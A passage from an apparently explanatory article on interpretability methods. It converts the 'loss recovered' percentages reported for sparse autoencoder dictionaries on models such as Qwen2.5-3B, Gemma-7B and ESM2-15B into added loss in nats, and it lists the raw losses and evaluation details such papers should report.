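The published scores for Pythia-70M at layer 1 and Qwen2.5-3B at layer 24 are almost identical, but the Qwen dictionary adds four times as much loss. It multiplies the model's perplexity by 3.8, compared with 1.4 for the Pythia dictionary. At layer 5, Pythia-70M's last layer, the dictionary clearly fails under either formula because its reconstruction is worse than replacing the activations with zeros.

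The paper's best-known result also looks different in nats. An Expander dictionary saves storage by limiting each feature's direction to a few of the activation's dimensions. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, a version with 7 dimensions per feature has 293 times fewer learned values in its decoder than the standard dictionary. It scores 82.8 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for the standard dictionary, and the paper divides the first score by the second to conclude that it retains 84 percent of the standard dictionary's recovery. But the compressed dictionary adds 2.35 nats of loss, about ten times the 0.23 nats that the standard one adds. The 84 percent figure is calculated correctly, but the zero-ablation baseline makes the difference between the dictionaries look small.

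Rounding limits how precisely a score can be converted to delta loss. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, where the gap between the ablated and original loss is 27.8 nats, a score rounded to 99 percent could mean any delta loss from 0.14 to 0.42 nats. Two dictionaries could therefore have the same rounded score there even if one adds up to three times as much loss as the other.

### A percentage that cannot be converted

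In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on ESM2-15B, a model that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained some of the features to match known biological concepts, such as the binding of a particular metal ion, and wanted to check that this hadn't harmed the reconstructions. Their main text shows loss recovered only as percentages on graphs, without the clean, spliced or ablated losses.

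A score of 95 percent on such a graph would mean that the autoencoder adds 0.05 nats of loss if the ablation gap is 1 nat, and 0.5 nats if the gap is 10. Gaps from ordinary language models can't be used to estimate the gap for a protein model, because there are only 20 standard amino acids. A uniform guess among them has a loss of about 3.0 nats, compared with 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

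Readers can still use the graphs to rank dictionaries, because the baseline doesn't affect the order within one setting. But Liu and colleagues conclude that their dictionary's reconstruction quality is comparable to that of the alternatives. Whether curves that look close support that conclusion depends on how many nats separate them.

Readers can sometimes recover the missing numbers themselves. The clean and ablated losses depend on the language model, the site and the text, but not on the dictionary, so anyone with the model can measure both and convert a published percentage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores of 95.2 and 95.8 percent for two layers of Llama-3.2-1B with no losses beside them. A reader who follows the same protocol could fill in the losses because the model's weights are public, but outsiders can't do this for GPT-4, whose weights are not.

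After Gao objected to zero ablation, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added the raw losses to the revised version of their paper, so readers do not have to do this work themselves.

### The minimum a paper should report

Two scores are directly comparable if they come from the same model, site, text and masking rules and use the same formula. If only the formula differs, one score can be converted to the other exactly, apart from rounding. If the text or context length differs, converting to nats removes the effect of the formula but not of the text, so small differences mean little. Across sites or models, even losses in nats aren't enough to establish which dictionary is better.

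To let readers make these comparisons, a paper should report at least:

- the clean and spliced losses, and the loss under at least one named ablation, all in nats per token
- the model, the layer and the exact site
- the evaluation text, the context length and the number of tokens scored
- which positions the splice and the ablation replace, and which positions count toward the average, including the first token and padding
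- whether any percentage comes from averaged losses or averaged ratios

A paper needs to report losses to enough decimal places for the ablation gap at each site. Two are plenty when the gap is 10 nats. At the attention output in layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the gap is 0.014 nats, so rounding to two decimals would hide nearly all the differences between the losses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report four decimals.

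Papers that train several copies of a dictionary should also say how they combined the copies' scores. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, one of three training runs for an Expander dictionary diverged. The published average scores are 82.1 percent with that run and 85.4 percent without it, a difference of about 0.7 nats of loss.

A paper that makes claims about changes in behaviour should also report the KL divergence in nats, because readers can't calculate it from the losses. A paper that reports a compute-equivalent should list the losses of the smaller models on the same text, or the floor and exponent of the scaling law.
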